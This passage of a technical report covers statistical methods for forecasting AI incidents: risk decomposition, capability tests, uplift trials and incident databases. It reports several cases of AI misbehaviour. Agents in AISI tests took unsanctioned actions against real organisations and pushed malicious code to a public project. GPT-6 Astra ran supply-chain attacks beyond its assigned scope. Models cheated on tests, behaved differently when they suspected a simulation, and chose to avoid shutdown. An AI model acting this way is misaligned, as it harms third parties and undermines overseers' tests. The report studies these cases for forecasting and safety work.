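Terrorism analysts in the United States argued over this problem. Several methods for deciding which infrastructure to protect used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Cox (2008) criticised it in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that the formula omits correlations among the three terms, and that these correlations can reverse its rankings. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's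 Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was more favourable to the general idea, and found that treating risk as "a function of" threat, vulnerability and consequences was a suitable framework for breaking it into parts. The two positions are compatible because risk can depend on all three terms without being their product.

Insurers face the same difficulty when they multiply the average number of claims by the average claim size. Awiszus and colleagues explain that this is valid if number and size are independent, and cite evidence that they are not independent for hacking breaches. A poorly protected firm can expect both more attacks and more severe ones.

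A forecaster who knows what drives both factors can correct the estimate by multiplying them within each possible future and then averaging the results. The chance of at least one incident should also be calculated within each future before averaging. If each unit in the first example stands for a tenth of an incident, the two futures have 0.1 and 2.5 expected incidents. The chances of at least one are then 10% and 92%, which average 51%. Putting the correct average number of incidents, 1.3, into the probability formula would instead give 73%.

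### When attackers and defenders respond to each other

Unlike an estimate of earthquake risk, a published estimate of which computer systems are most at risk may well affect the next attack, because attackers can read it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they look unlikely to work. He chooses the middle one, so the attacks the experts considered most likely have a probability of zero. Another attacker, unsure what will work, copies the experts' first choice, so any ranking would prove correct, even a random one.

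Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker chooses between two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and that a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. A defender using a conventional analysis would predict plan B and protect only against that.

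But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether plan B will work, and there is a 40% chance that he learns it will fail and switches to plan A. Protecting only against plan B would now save 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the protection would save 576,000. The estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but the defender's mistake was predicting the attacker's choice from what the defender knew, when the attacker was going to know more. If the attacker cannot learn anything that would change his choice, protecting only against plan B is still better.

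In the rate equation, an attacker's decisions can affect both h(t) and v(t). Brown and Cox describe a patient attacker who waits for a day when success is likely, and so attacks less often but succeeds in a larger share of attempts. Suppose attempted break-ins fall from 100 a year to 20, while the success rate rises from 1% to 10%. Incidents double from one a year to two, but a forecaster who multiplies the new number of attempts by the old success rate will predict 0.2.

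Defenders also affect one another. In the models that Awiszus and colleagues review, a firm's chance of infection depends on the security of the firms connected to it, and firms may buy insurance instead of improving their defences. Surveying a firm's own security would therefore not be enough to measure its vulnerability.

One defender of the terrorism formula objected that these were toy examples. Brown and Cox correctly replied that one counterexample disproves a general claim, but it does not show how large the error usually is. The size of the error depends on how much attackers know and how freely they can choose. In the earlier hospital example, a break-in went from likely to nearly certain when attackers searched for unpatched hospitals.

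### When a new capability changes a relation learned from past data

Suppose an AI system has caused no incident of a certain kind in three years. If the incident rate was constant at r a year, the chance of this record was exp(−3r). That chance is 5% when r is about 1 and lower at higher rates, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 1 incident a year.

Now suppose exposure doubled every year, from 1 unit to 2 and then 4, and will reach 8 next year. The seven units of use so far produced no incidents, which gives an upper bound of about 0.43 incidents per unit, or about 3.4 incidents over next year's eight units. Next year could therefore be much more dangerous than the clean record makes it seem. The bound is not a prediction, and the true rate could still be close to zero.

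The adjustment for exposure works only if a unit of use next year carries the same risk as before. If a new model causes hazardous events twice as often per use, the bound doubles to about 6.8. If the model can do something no earlier model could, the past record gives no bound for incidents that depend on that ability.

Gradual improvement in capability can cause an abrupt rise in incidents. If an attack has ten steps and all of them must succeed, an agent that completes each step half the time will finish about one attack in 1,000, while one that completes each step 80% of the time will finish about one in nine. A forecaster with data only on weaker agents might have concluded that capability barely affects the number of incidents.

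Models that rely on recent history can score well and still fail when conditions change. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, a conflict-forecasting project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Simple models based largely on past values of the outcome came close to the project's accuracy targets, but a model that used only past values would miss every new outbreak of conflict and every end to one. A forecast that carries last year's AI incident rate forward has the same weakness, and its accuracy in years when the rate barely changes is no evidence that it would predict a change.

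### When new kinds of incident appear

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible AI catastrophes into those already observed, those imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. An analyst who uses only past incidents leaves out the last two groups. The paper calls this the Lucretius problem, the writer Nassim Taleb's term for the belief that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen.

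The rate equation uses separate values of exposure, hazard and vulnerability for each kind of incident, and the total rate is the sum of their products. Each new kind also needs its own starting date. Suppose a ten-year record contains two incidents of a kthat became possible only a year ago. Dividing by ten years gives a rate of 0.2 a year, while dividing by the one relevant year gives 2. The second figure is very uncertain because it rests on two events, but the first is wrong because it includes nine years when such incidents were impossible. Carpenter and colleagues allow for this by measuring each kind of incident from the time it could first occur.

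For incidents that have never happened, they propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. They take the idea from a US government request for insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined attack in Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, the amount of explosive, the quantity of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. Repeating the exercise identifies some possible incidents that no one had imagined, so that someone can at least attempt an estimate.

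Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical model implies that an analyst who overlooks imagined incidents underestimates the total risk. This follows almost directly from the model's assumption that the underwriters' estimates are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that no real event is available to check those estimates, and they include random error in the model. But a shared tendency to overrate vivid stories would not cancel out the way random errors tend to. The procedure also leaves out incidents nobody has imagined, so it would understate the total risk even if the estimate for every imagined scenario were accurate.

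### When incidents share a cause or trigger others

A forecaster may have the right expected number of incidents and still misjudge the probability of at least one. Suppose the expected number for a year is 0.4. If incidents are independent, that probability is 33%. If they always come in groups of ten, perhaps because one flaw affects ten organisations at once, the expected number of groups is 0.04 and the probability falls to about 4%.

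Grouping also makes a very bad year far more likely. The chance of ten or more incidents in the year is about 2 in 100 billion if incidents are independent, but about 4% if they come in groups of ten. An emergency service that prepared for single incidents would plan for the right average but have too few people when a group occurred. More generally, Cox (2009), in *Some Limitations of Frequency as a Component of Risk*, questions the textbook rule that the frequency and severity of harmful events determine risk.

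Awiszus and colleagues distinguish two sources of such groups. Several firms may share a weakness, such as a flaw in the same software, or an incident may spread from one victim to the next, as the WannaCry and NotPetya malware did. For a shared weakness, modellers can make the incident rate random, so that it rises for all the affected firms when someone discovers the flaw. Given the path of this shared rate, they can again treat incidents at different firms as independent.

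Spread from one victim to another calls for a self-exciting event model, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. The standard version is the Hawkes process, after the statistician Alan G. Hawkes:

r(t) = μ(t) + sum of φ(t − tᵢ) over all past incidents

Here μ(t) is the background rate, tᵢ is the time of a past incident, and φ describes how much that incident adds to the rate as time passes. Usually, φ is large at first and then fades. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) uses such a process because it produces bursts of attacks with quieter periods between them.

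The area under φ is the average number of incidents that one incident directly triggers. If it is 0.5, one background incident leads to an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 incidents, including itself. An expected total of 0.4 incidents in a year then requires 0.2 background incidents, if the later ones follow within the year. The chance of at least one incident is 18%, compared with 33% if incidents were independent. If the average number triggered reaches 1, the expected total grows without limit.

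Bursts of incidents can look similar whether they come from a shared weakness or from one incident triggering others, and confusing the two causes leads to bad forecasts. Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, simulated cyberattacks that each triggered 0.71 others on average, while the publication of software flaws caused many more. When they fitted a standard Hawkes model that ignored the publications, they estimated that each attack triggered 1.04 others, which would mean runaway spread. When they included the publications, the estimate was 0.69. With real attack records the true value is unknown, but choosing better which flaws to include nearly halved the estimate.

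The amount of data can also affect whether events appear to trigger one another. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) analysed alerts from software that detects network intrusions. In a random 1% sample, the best fit was a self-exciting model, in which each event makes further events more likely. In the full dataset, the estimated triggering was substantially weaker, and the alerts looked more like events whose rate changes smoothly. Alerts are not incidents, since many cause no harm, but the result is a reason not to infer contagion from a few clusters.

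Another approach borrows from epidemiology. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) describes a shift from models that treat attacks as independent to self-exciting models, and then to epidemic models, which tie the incident rate to the number of machines already infected. Researchers developed these tools for cyberattacks in general. Applying them to AI incidents would require records precise enough to show which incidents shared an underlying fault and which triggered others.

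### What a capability trend can contribute

Capability trends are still relevant to incident forecasts despite these difficulties. If no available system can carry out a certain attack, the rate of AI incidents that depend on it is zero. A capability trend therefore helps estimate when such incidents will become possible, although it cannot give their probability after that.

Capability can also serve as an explanatory variable, a measured quantity that helps to predict another. The technique is common. *Universal Components of Real-world Diffusion Dynamics based on Point Processes* (2017) describes models of product adoption in which event rates depend on such variables, and Awiszus and colleagues give a cyber-incident rate that depends on a firm's characteristics and on time. For AI, a simple version would be

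h(t) = exp(a + b × C(t))

where C(t) is a capability score and a and b are numbers that a forecaster estimates from data. Suppose b is 0.05 for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The recent growth of 14 points a year would then double the number of hazardous events per use each year. With b at zero, capability would have no effect, and with b at −0.05, hazardous events per use would halve each year. The score is never itself a probability, and it affects the forecast only through b.

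The value of b probably differs between kinds of incident, and may well be negative for simple errors and positive for attacks that require skill. It is hard to estimate from yearly totals because capability and use have risen together, so either could explain a rise in incidents. Comparing stronger and weaker models in the same year would help, as long as the forecaster allows for differences in who uses them and for what. The fair test of whether capability matters is whether adding it to an equation based on use alone improves predictions of incidents left out of the fitting.

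### Conditions for sound separation

Separate estimates of exposure, hazard and vulnerability give a sound forecast under these conditions:

- All the estimates refer to the same kind of incident, the same period, and the same users and targets, and they assume the same safeguards.
- The forecaster has measured how each factor is changing, with separate figures for uses that differ greatly in risk.
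- Where capability or another common driver moves several factors, the forecaster multiplies within each possible future before averaging.
- Attackers and defenders are unlikely to change their behaviour much during the period, or the model includes their responses.
- The systems and uses in the forecast are similar enough to those in the past data for the old relations to hold.
- New kinds of incident have their own terms and starting dates, and the forecaster states which kinds the total leaves out.
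- The step from an expected number to a probability allows for shared causes and for incidents that trigger others.

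## Controlled tests of AI systems and of the people they assist

Before anyone has used a model, there are no incidents to learn from, so forecasters can use controlled tests to estimate how dangerous it is. Three designs are common. A capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful when testers tell it to try. A behaviour test measures how likely a model is to do harmful things that nobody requested. An uplift trial gives AI to one group of people but not to another, then compares how many in each group complete the same tasks.

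The relevant test depends on the kind of incident. Capability tests help estimate the chance that a criminal who directs a model to attack a network will succeed. Propensity tests matter when a customer gives an agent an innocent task, and uplift tests matter when a novice attempts a difficult project with AI as an adviser. None of these tests measures how many people will use AI in these ways, so forecasters need another source for those numbers.

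### Capability: attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulation called The Last Ones, in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. It requires a model to link many steps across several machines, whereas simpler hacking tests check one skill at a time.

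In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 and never finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

In an attack this long, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of completing the whole attack. If every step were equally hard and independent, a model that completed the attack 30% of the time would pass each step about 96% of the time. Raising the per-step success rate to 98% would raise the completion rate to about 52%.

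The simulation left out much of what protects a real network. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems to which it already had access, but that the test could not show whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

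But the test may also understate what an attacker could achieve. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Last Ones contained a planted route for an attacker, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has none. Two OpenAI models solved it. The table combines the earlier results with the counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The intervals are calculated from the counts alone, treating attempts as independent.

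| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

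The results on The Last Ones are too few to rank Mythos Preview above GPT-5.5. The change on Zero Energy is much clearer, because the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median cost of a successful attack also fell, from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Lower costs matter to an incident forecast because an attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts.

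Zero Energy was easier than a well-run company's network in some respects. It had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to an intrusion. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. AISI disabled the models' safeguards and did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Without a security team, the test is perhaps too easy to represent an attack on a bank, but the network may be a harder target than a small firm with old software.

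AISI found that raising the limit on computing power in a test changes how capable agents appear and how fast the best models seem to improve. A forecaster who compares this year's score with last year's therefore needs to know whether that limit changed. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so a success rate may include runs in which the model bypassed the intended problem.

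### Behaviour: acts that nobody requested

AISI's best-known evidence on propensity came from a capability test. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

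To measure the most that the models could do, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity, and had given the agents open internet access. This is sensible for a capability test, but the public does not get models in this configuration, so the results are hard to apply to ordinary use.

The models took such action in 10 of 122 runs (8%), but the rate varied widely between them. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The other five models never did so in the remaining 44 runs, but an average of about nine runs each is weak evidence of good behaviour. Even if the runs were independent, a model with no failures in nine runs could have a true failure rate as high as 28% (the one-sided 95% upper bound).

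The runs were also not independent. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. An agent also left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. One failure therefore made others more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its intended scope. Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, so the mistake was not the only cause.

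Another reason not to use 21% as a general rate for Mythos 5 is that AISI examined these runs in response to an alarm from its security monitoring. Tests examined because something went wrong will, on average, show a higher failure rate than tests chosen at random. AISI has begun auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which could correct for this.

In September, AISI tested the behaviour directly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes scenarios in which another language model simulated everything the tested model could reach, so no action affected a real system. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers and checked whether the model would attack targets outside its assigned task by corrupting software that other people would install (a supply-chain attack).

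Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI explicitly stated in the instructions which systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, but when an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes took that as approval.

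It is tempting to treat the three percentages as a rising trend in willingness to misbehave. But the count covers completed attacks, which also require skill:

rate of completed attacks = chance of attempting one × chance of completing it

Suppose both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 30% of runs. If the older model completed 21% of its attempts and the newer one 97%, their rates of completed attacks would be 6.3% and about 29%, even though neither was more likely to attempt one. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, so greater skill probably doesn't fully explain the increase. A forecaster would need separate figures for attempts and completions to know how much each contributed.

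AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, meaning that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. This could bias the rate in either direction, since a model might behave better when it suspects a test or attack more freely because it believes nobody can be hurt.

Measured failure rates also depend on the choice of scenarios. In AISI's technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), most scenarios began with a summary of supposed earlier work, so that the model appeared to be partway through a long task. Such summaries had played a part in the July incident. It is reasonable to look for a failure where it has happened before, but the resulting rate applies to situations like the July incident.

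OpenAI reports a different ranking from its own tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be correct, because a model may follow most restrictions more reliably and still be worse in one type of situation. In September, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The disagreement means that forecasters need to specify the act and the setting when they estimate propensity, just as they have to specify the type of event when they forecast incidents.

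AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), uses 100 varied scenarios to measure how common unsanctioned supply-chain attacks are. The variety makes the measured rate less dependent on the peculiarities of any one challenge, but the scenarios are not representative of customers' work because AISI assigns the model a cybersecurity task in each one.

### Uplift: novices in a biology laboratory

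A model's extensive knowledge of biology may be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers gave 77 of them access to the internet and to AI models with the safety classifiers switched off, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only.

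Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three tasks in the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) did so. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

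The trial produced only nine successes, too few to show whether AI helped. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters had also expected many more successes. With so few, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

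The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five separate tasks, and the clearest difference was in growing cells, at 68.8% against 55.3%. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues combined the tasks using a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, there is about an 86% probability that AI raised the chance of success. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

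The transcripts suggest why the AI models' strong scores on biology tests did not lead to more success. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Participants who used AI more were no better at growing cells.

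The models are also old by the standards of the field. The trial began in June 2025 with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and participants received GPT-5 only partway through. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore does not apply to models from late 2026. To estimate how uplift changes as capability grows, researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models and similar participants.

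The trial also left out parts of a real project. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one continuous project. The trial therefore provides little evidence about someone who has to acquire equipment or a trained biologist who can recognise a model's mistakes.

Even with a precise uplift figure, an incident forecast would still need estimates of how many people attempt a dangerous project and how likely they are to succeed without AI. Suppose 20 novices a year make an attempt, each with a 1% chance of success without AI. The chance of at least one success in a year is then 18%. For the whole core sequence, Hong and colleagues' model gives a multiplier of 1.32, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying that multiplier to this invented case raises the chance to 23%, with a range from 13% to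 38%.

Now suppose the availability of AI also encourages another 20 people to try. At the same multiplier, the chance rises to 41%. An uplift trial cannot detect this effect because the researchers assign the task to every participant. The number of people who attempt a project could matter more than how much AI helps each of them.

### From one run to many

When n independent runs each have the same chance p of a harmful act, the earlier formula for the chance of at least one harmful output reduces to

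P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ten runs of AISI's September test would have a 48% chance of including at least one completed attack at GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate of 6.3%, and a 97% chance at GPT-6 Astra's 29.2%. Even a rate of 0.1% gives a 63% chance over 1,000 runs. These figures apply only to repeated runs of the same test, because ordinary use involves different tasks and safeguards.

Suppose a company used GPT-6 Astra for similar work, with a filter that stopped 99% of the attacks. The rate of attacks getting through would fall to 0.29% per run, but over 1,000 runs there would still be a 95% chance of at least one. The 99% is an assumption, since AISI switched the filters off and did not measure how many attacks they would stop. The company would have to test the filter against the attacks this model attempts, and those that get through might share a feature that the filter always misses.

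The average attack rate is not enough to calculate the chance of an attack when the same prompt is repeated. An average of 29.2% could mean that the model attacks 29.2% of the time in every scenario, or that it always attacks in 29.2% of scenarios and never in the others. If a company runs one scenario ten times without knowing how the model behaves in it, the chance of at least one attack is 97% in the first case and 29% in the second, although the expected number of attacks is about 2.9 in both.

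For the same reason, repeating a few prompts many times adds less information than it seems to. If n runs consist of groups of m runs with the same prompt, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the equivalent number of independent runs is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a tester runs each of ten prompts ten times and the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.5, the 100 runs provide about as much information as 18 independent runs. A confidence interval that treats all 100 as independent will make the rate look far more certain than it is.

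Correlation between failures in actual use is harder to correct, whether it comes from a shared fault or from one failure causing another. In AISI's July test, agents could affect later runs through what they left on the internet. Testing each agent in isolation would have prevented that behaviour from appearing.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

To forecast rare failures, Jones and colleagues start from each query's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing a harmful output. They can measure a chance of one in a million without waiting for the output to appear, because a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it might write.

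The method relies on a regularity in the highest values. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, the relation is approximately

−log(−log p) = c + d × log n

where c and d come from the fitted line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, predicts this pattern for a broad class of distributions.

A made-up example shows how the extrapolation works. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the pattern holds, each further tenfold increase cuts the exponent by a third again, so one query in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 will have a probability of at least 1 in 60. A developer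 who tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no harmful output.

Jones and colleagues tested misuse forecasts on Claude models from 2024, using requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for the most dangerous query came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, over a wider range of sample sizes than the earlier 86% figure covered.

The average error over that range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The method is therefore likely to be roughly right most of the time and badly wrong in some cases.

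More reassuringly, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. With 1,000 test queries, forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output across a whole deployment were off by an average factor of about 20.

The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose a harmful action, such as avoiding being shut down, under different standing instructions from developers. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no instruction in the small test had made the harmful choice more likely than not. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match what it does as an agent with access to real systems.

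None of these results covers the adaptive attackers or new uses mentioned earlier. Each new model also needs a new test, so the method cannot predict next year's failure rate from a forecast of capability growth. The method is also harder to apply to agents, because Jones and colleagues studied single responses, while a long agent run contains many actions that depend on one another.

Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment and tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries as a measure of danger. This would help a developer notice a gradual change in what users ask, but it would give little warning if someone found a new use for the model and caused harm the same day.

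## Incident records and rates per unit of use

Laboratory tests show what AI systems do under chosen conditions. Forecasters use records of past incidents to learn how often the systems cause harm in ordinary use. Wheatley and colleagues could divide the number of nuclear accidents by the number of operating reactors, but AI forecasters usually lack reliable figures for either incidents or use. Many incidents never reach a database, and for most kinds of harm nobody publishes how much people use the systems involved.

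### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection built mainly from news reports. Anyone can submit a report, and reports of the same event share one numbered entry. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the database's size in October 2025 as 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. By September 21, 2026, the incident IDs on its home page had reached 1697, though this may not equal the total number of incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which finds events by scanning news media.

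The two collections define incidents differently, and legislators have written narrower definitions. The table draws on the comparison in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

| Definition | Must harm have happened? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | No, near harm also counts | Alleged harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system |
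| OECD "incident" | Yes, and possible future harm is a separate "hazard" | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment |
| EU AI Act "serious incident" | Yes | Similar harms, mostly with a minimum severity, such as death or irreversible disruption of infrastructure |
| California "critical safety incident" | Usually | Severe events involving frontier models, including some cases where a model deceives its developer |

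In AISI's July test, for example, a maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code before it did harm. As a near miss, this counts as an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition, but it would be at most a hazard under the OECD's.

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Another count for 2025 gives 346, which would make the rise 48%. The counts probably differ because the database keeps adding incidents from past years. In September 2026, for example, it added the arrest of a Kansas police lieutenant, reported in October 2022, and an October 2024 knife attack in Zürich that the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT. Later counts of the same year therefore tend to be higher. To compare two years fairly, an analyst should count each one the same length of time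 after it ended.

A Kansas police officer used a network of licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. Cases like this have little to do with the frontier models that capability indices measure, yet they count toward the same incident total. To relate incidents to a capability trend, a forecaster first has to sort them by type of system.

It is also unclear when repeated harm should count as one incident or as many, and the total can vary widely depending on the rule. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched both collections for 2025 conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database. Some concerned one person, while another reported a company's statement about its whole user base, so the estimated number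 of harms in those 12 entries ranged from 10,014 to 110,025. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

### Three reasons for a rising count

Written as a formula, the expected number of incidents in a database is

recorded incidents = number of uses × incident rate per use × chance that an incident is recorded

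The total could rise because of more use, a higher incident rate per use, or a higher chance that an incident is recorded. Suppose recorded incidents increase by 55%, as in Stanford's figures, while use triples. If the chance of recording stayed the same, the incident rate per use has fallen by almost half. If the chance of recording halved, the rate per use has hardly changed.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If each step has a 70% chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded, about 12% of incidents reach the database. If the chance rises to 80% per step, about 26% do, so recorded incidents would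 more than double without any change in how often harm occurs.

Recorded incidents are a biased sample. Mengesha and colleagues expect good coverage of a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media in English, or a fatal crash that a regulator investigates, but poor coverage of a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people report such incidents in English. The people affected may not know that an AI system was responsible.

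Companies miss some failures too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company's own records can therefore depend on whether customers complain. Companies may also keep known failures private to protect their reputations.

Incident counts can be compared over time if the database captures a constant share of incidents. A database that always captures one incident in ten will still record twice as many when incidents double. But public interest in AI has grown greatly, which encourages journalists to report more incidents. As AI becomes ordinary, they may lose interest in failures that once made headlines. Because these effects push in opposite directions and vary from year to year, a fixed correction factor will not remove them.

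New reporting laws will only partly help forecasters count incidents. The EU AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents to authorities, and California's law requires them from developers of frontier models. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither law requires the reports to be published, so regulators may have better counts than outside forecasters do.

### Media records against mandatory reports

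Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare news-based incident records with mandatory ones. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and to report their mileage each year. Companies that fail to report face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database.

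During the period that both cover, the database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports. A news-based source would miss minor collisions, but if it missed a steady share of them, its monthly counts would still rise and fall with the DMV's. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means none, so one series accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Slow reporting was not the main reason for the weak correlation, because shifting the series by up to six months in either direction raised it to 0.199 at most, which was not statistically significant.

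Abraham and colleagues also adapted a method from public health, where officials with incomplete case counts still have to judge whether a disease is spreading. They sorted each month into one of six phases:

- no evidence of incidents
- rare incidents
- rapid expansion
- a persistently high rate without effective controls
- a persistent but reduced rate with controls
- rare incidents with controls

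The rules depend on how a month's count compares with the average for that series and whether the recent trend is upwards.

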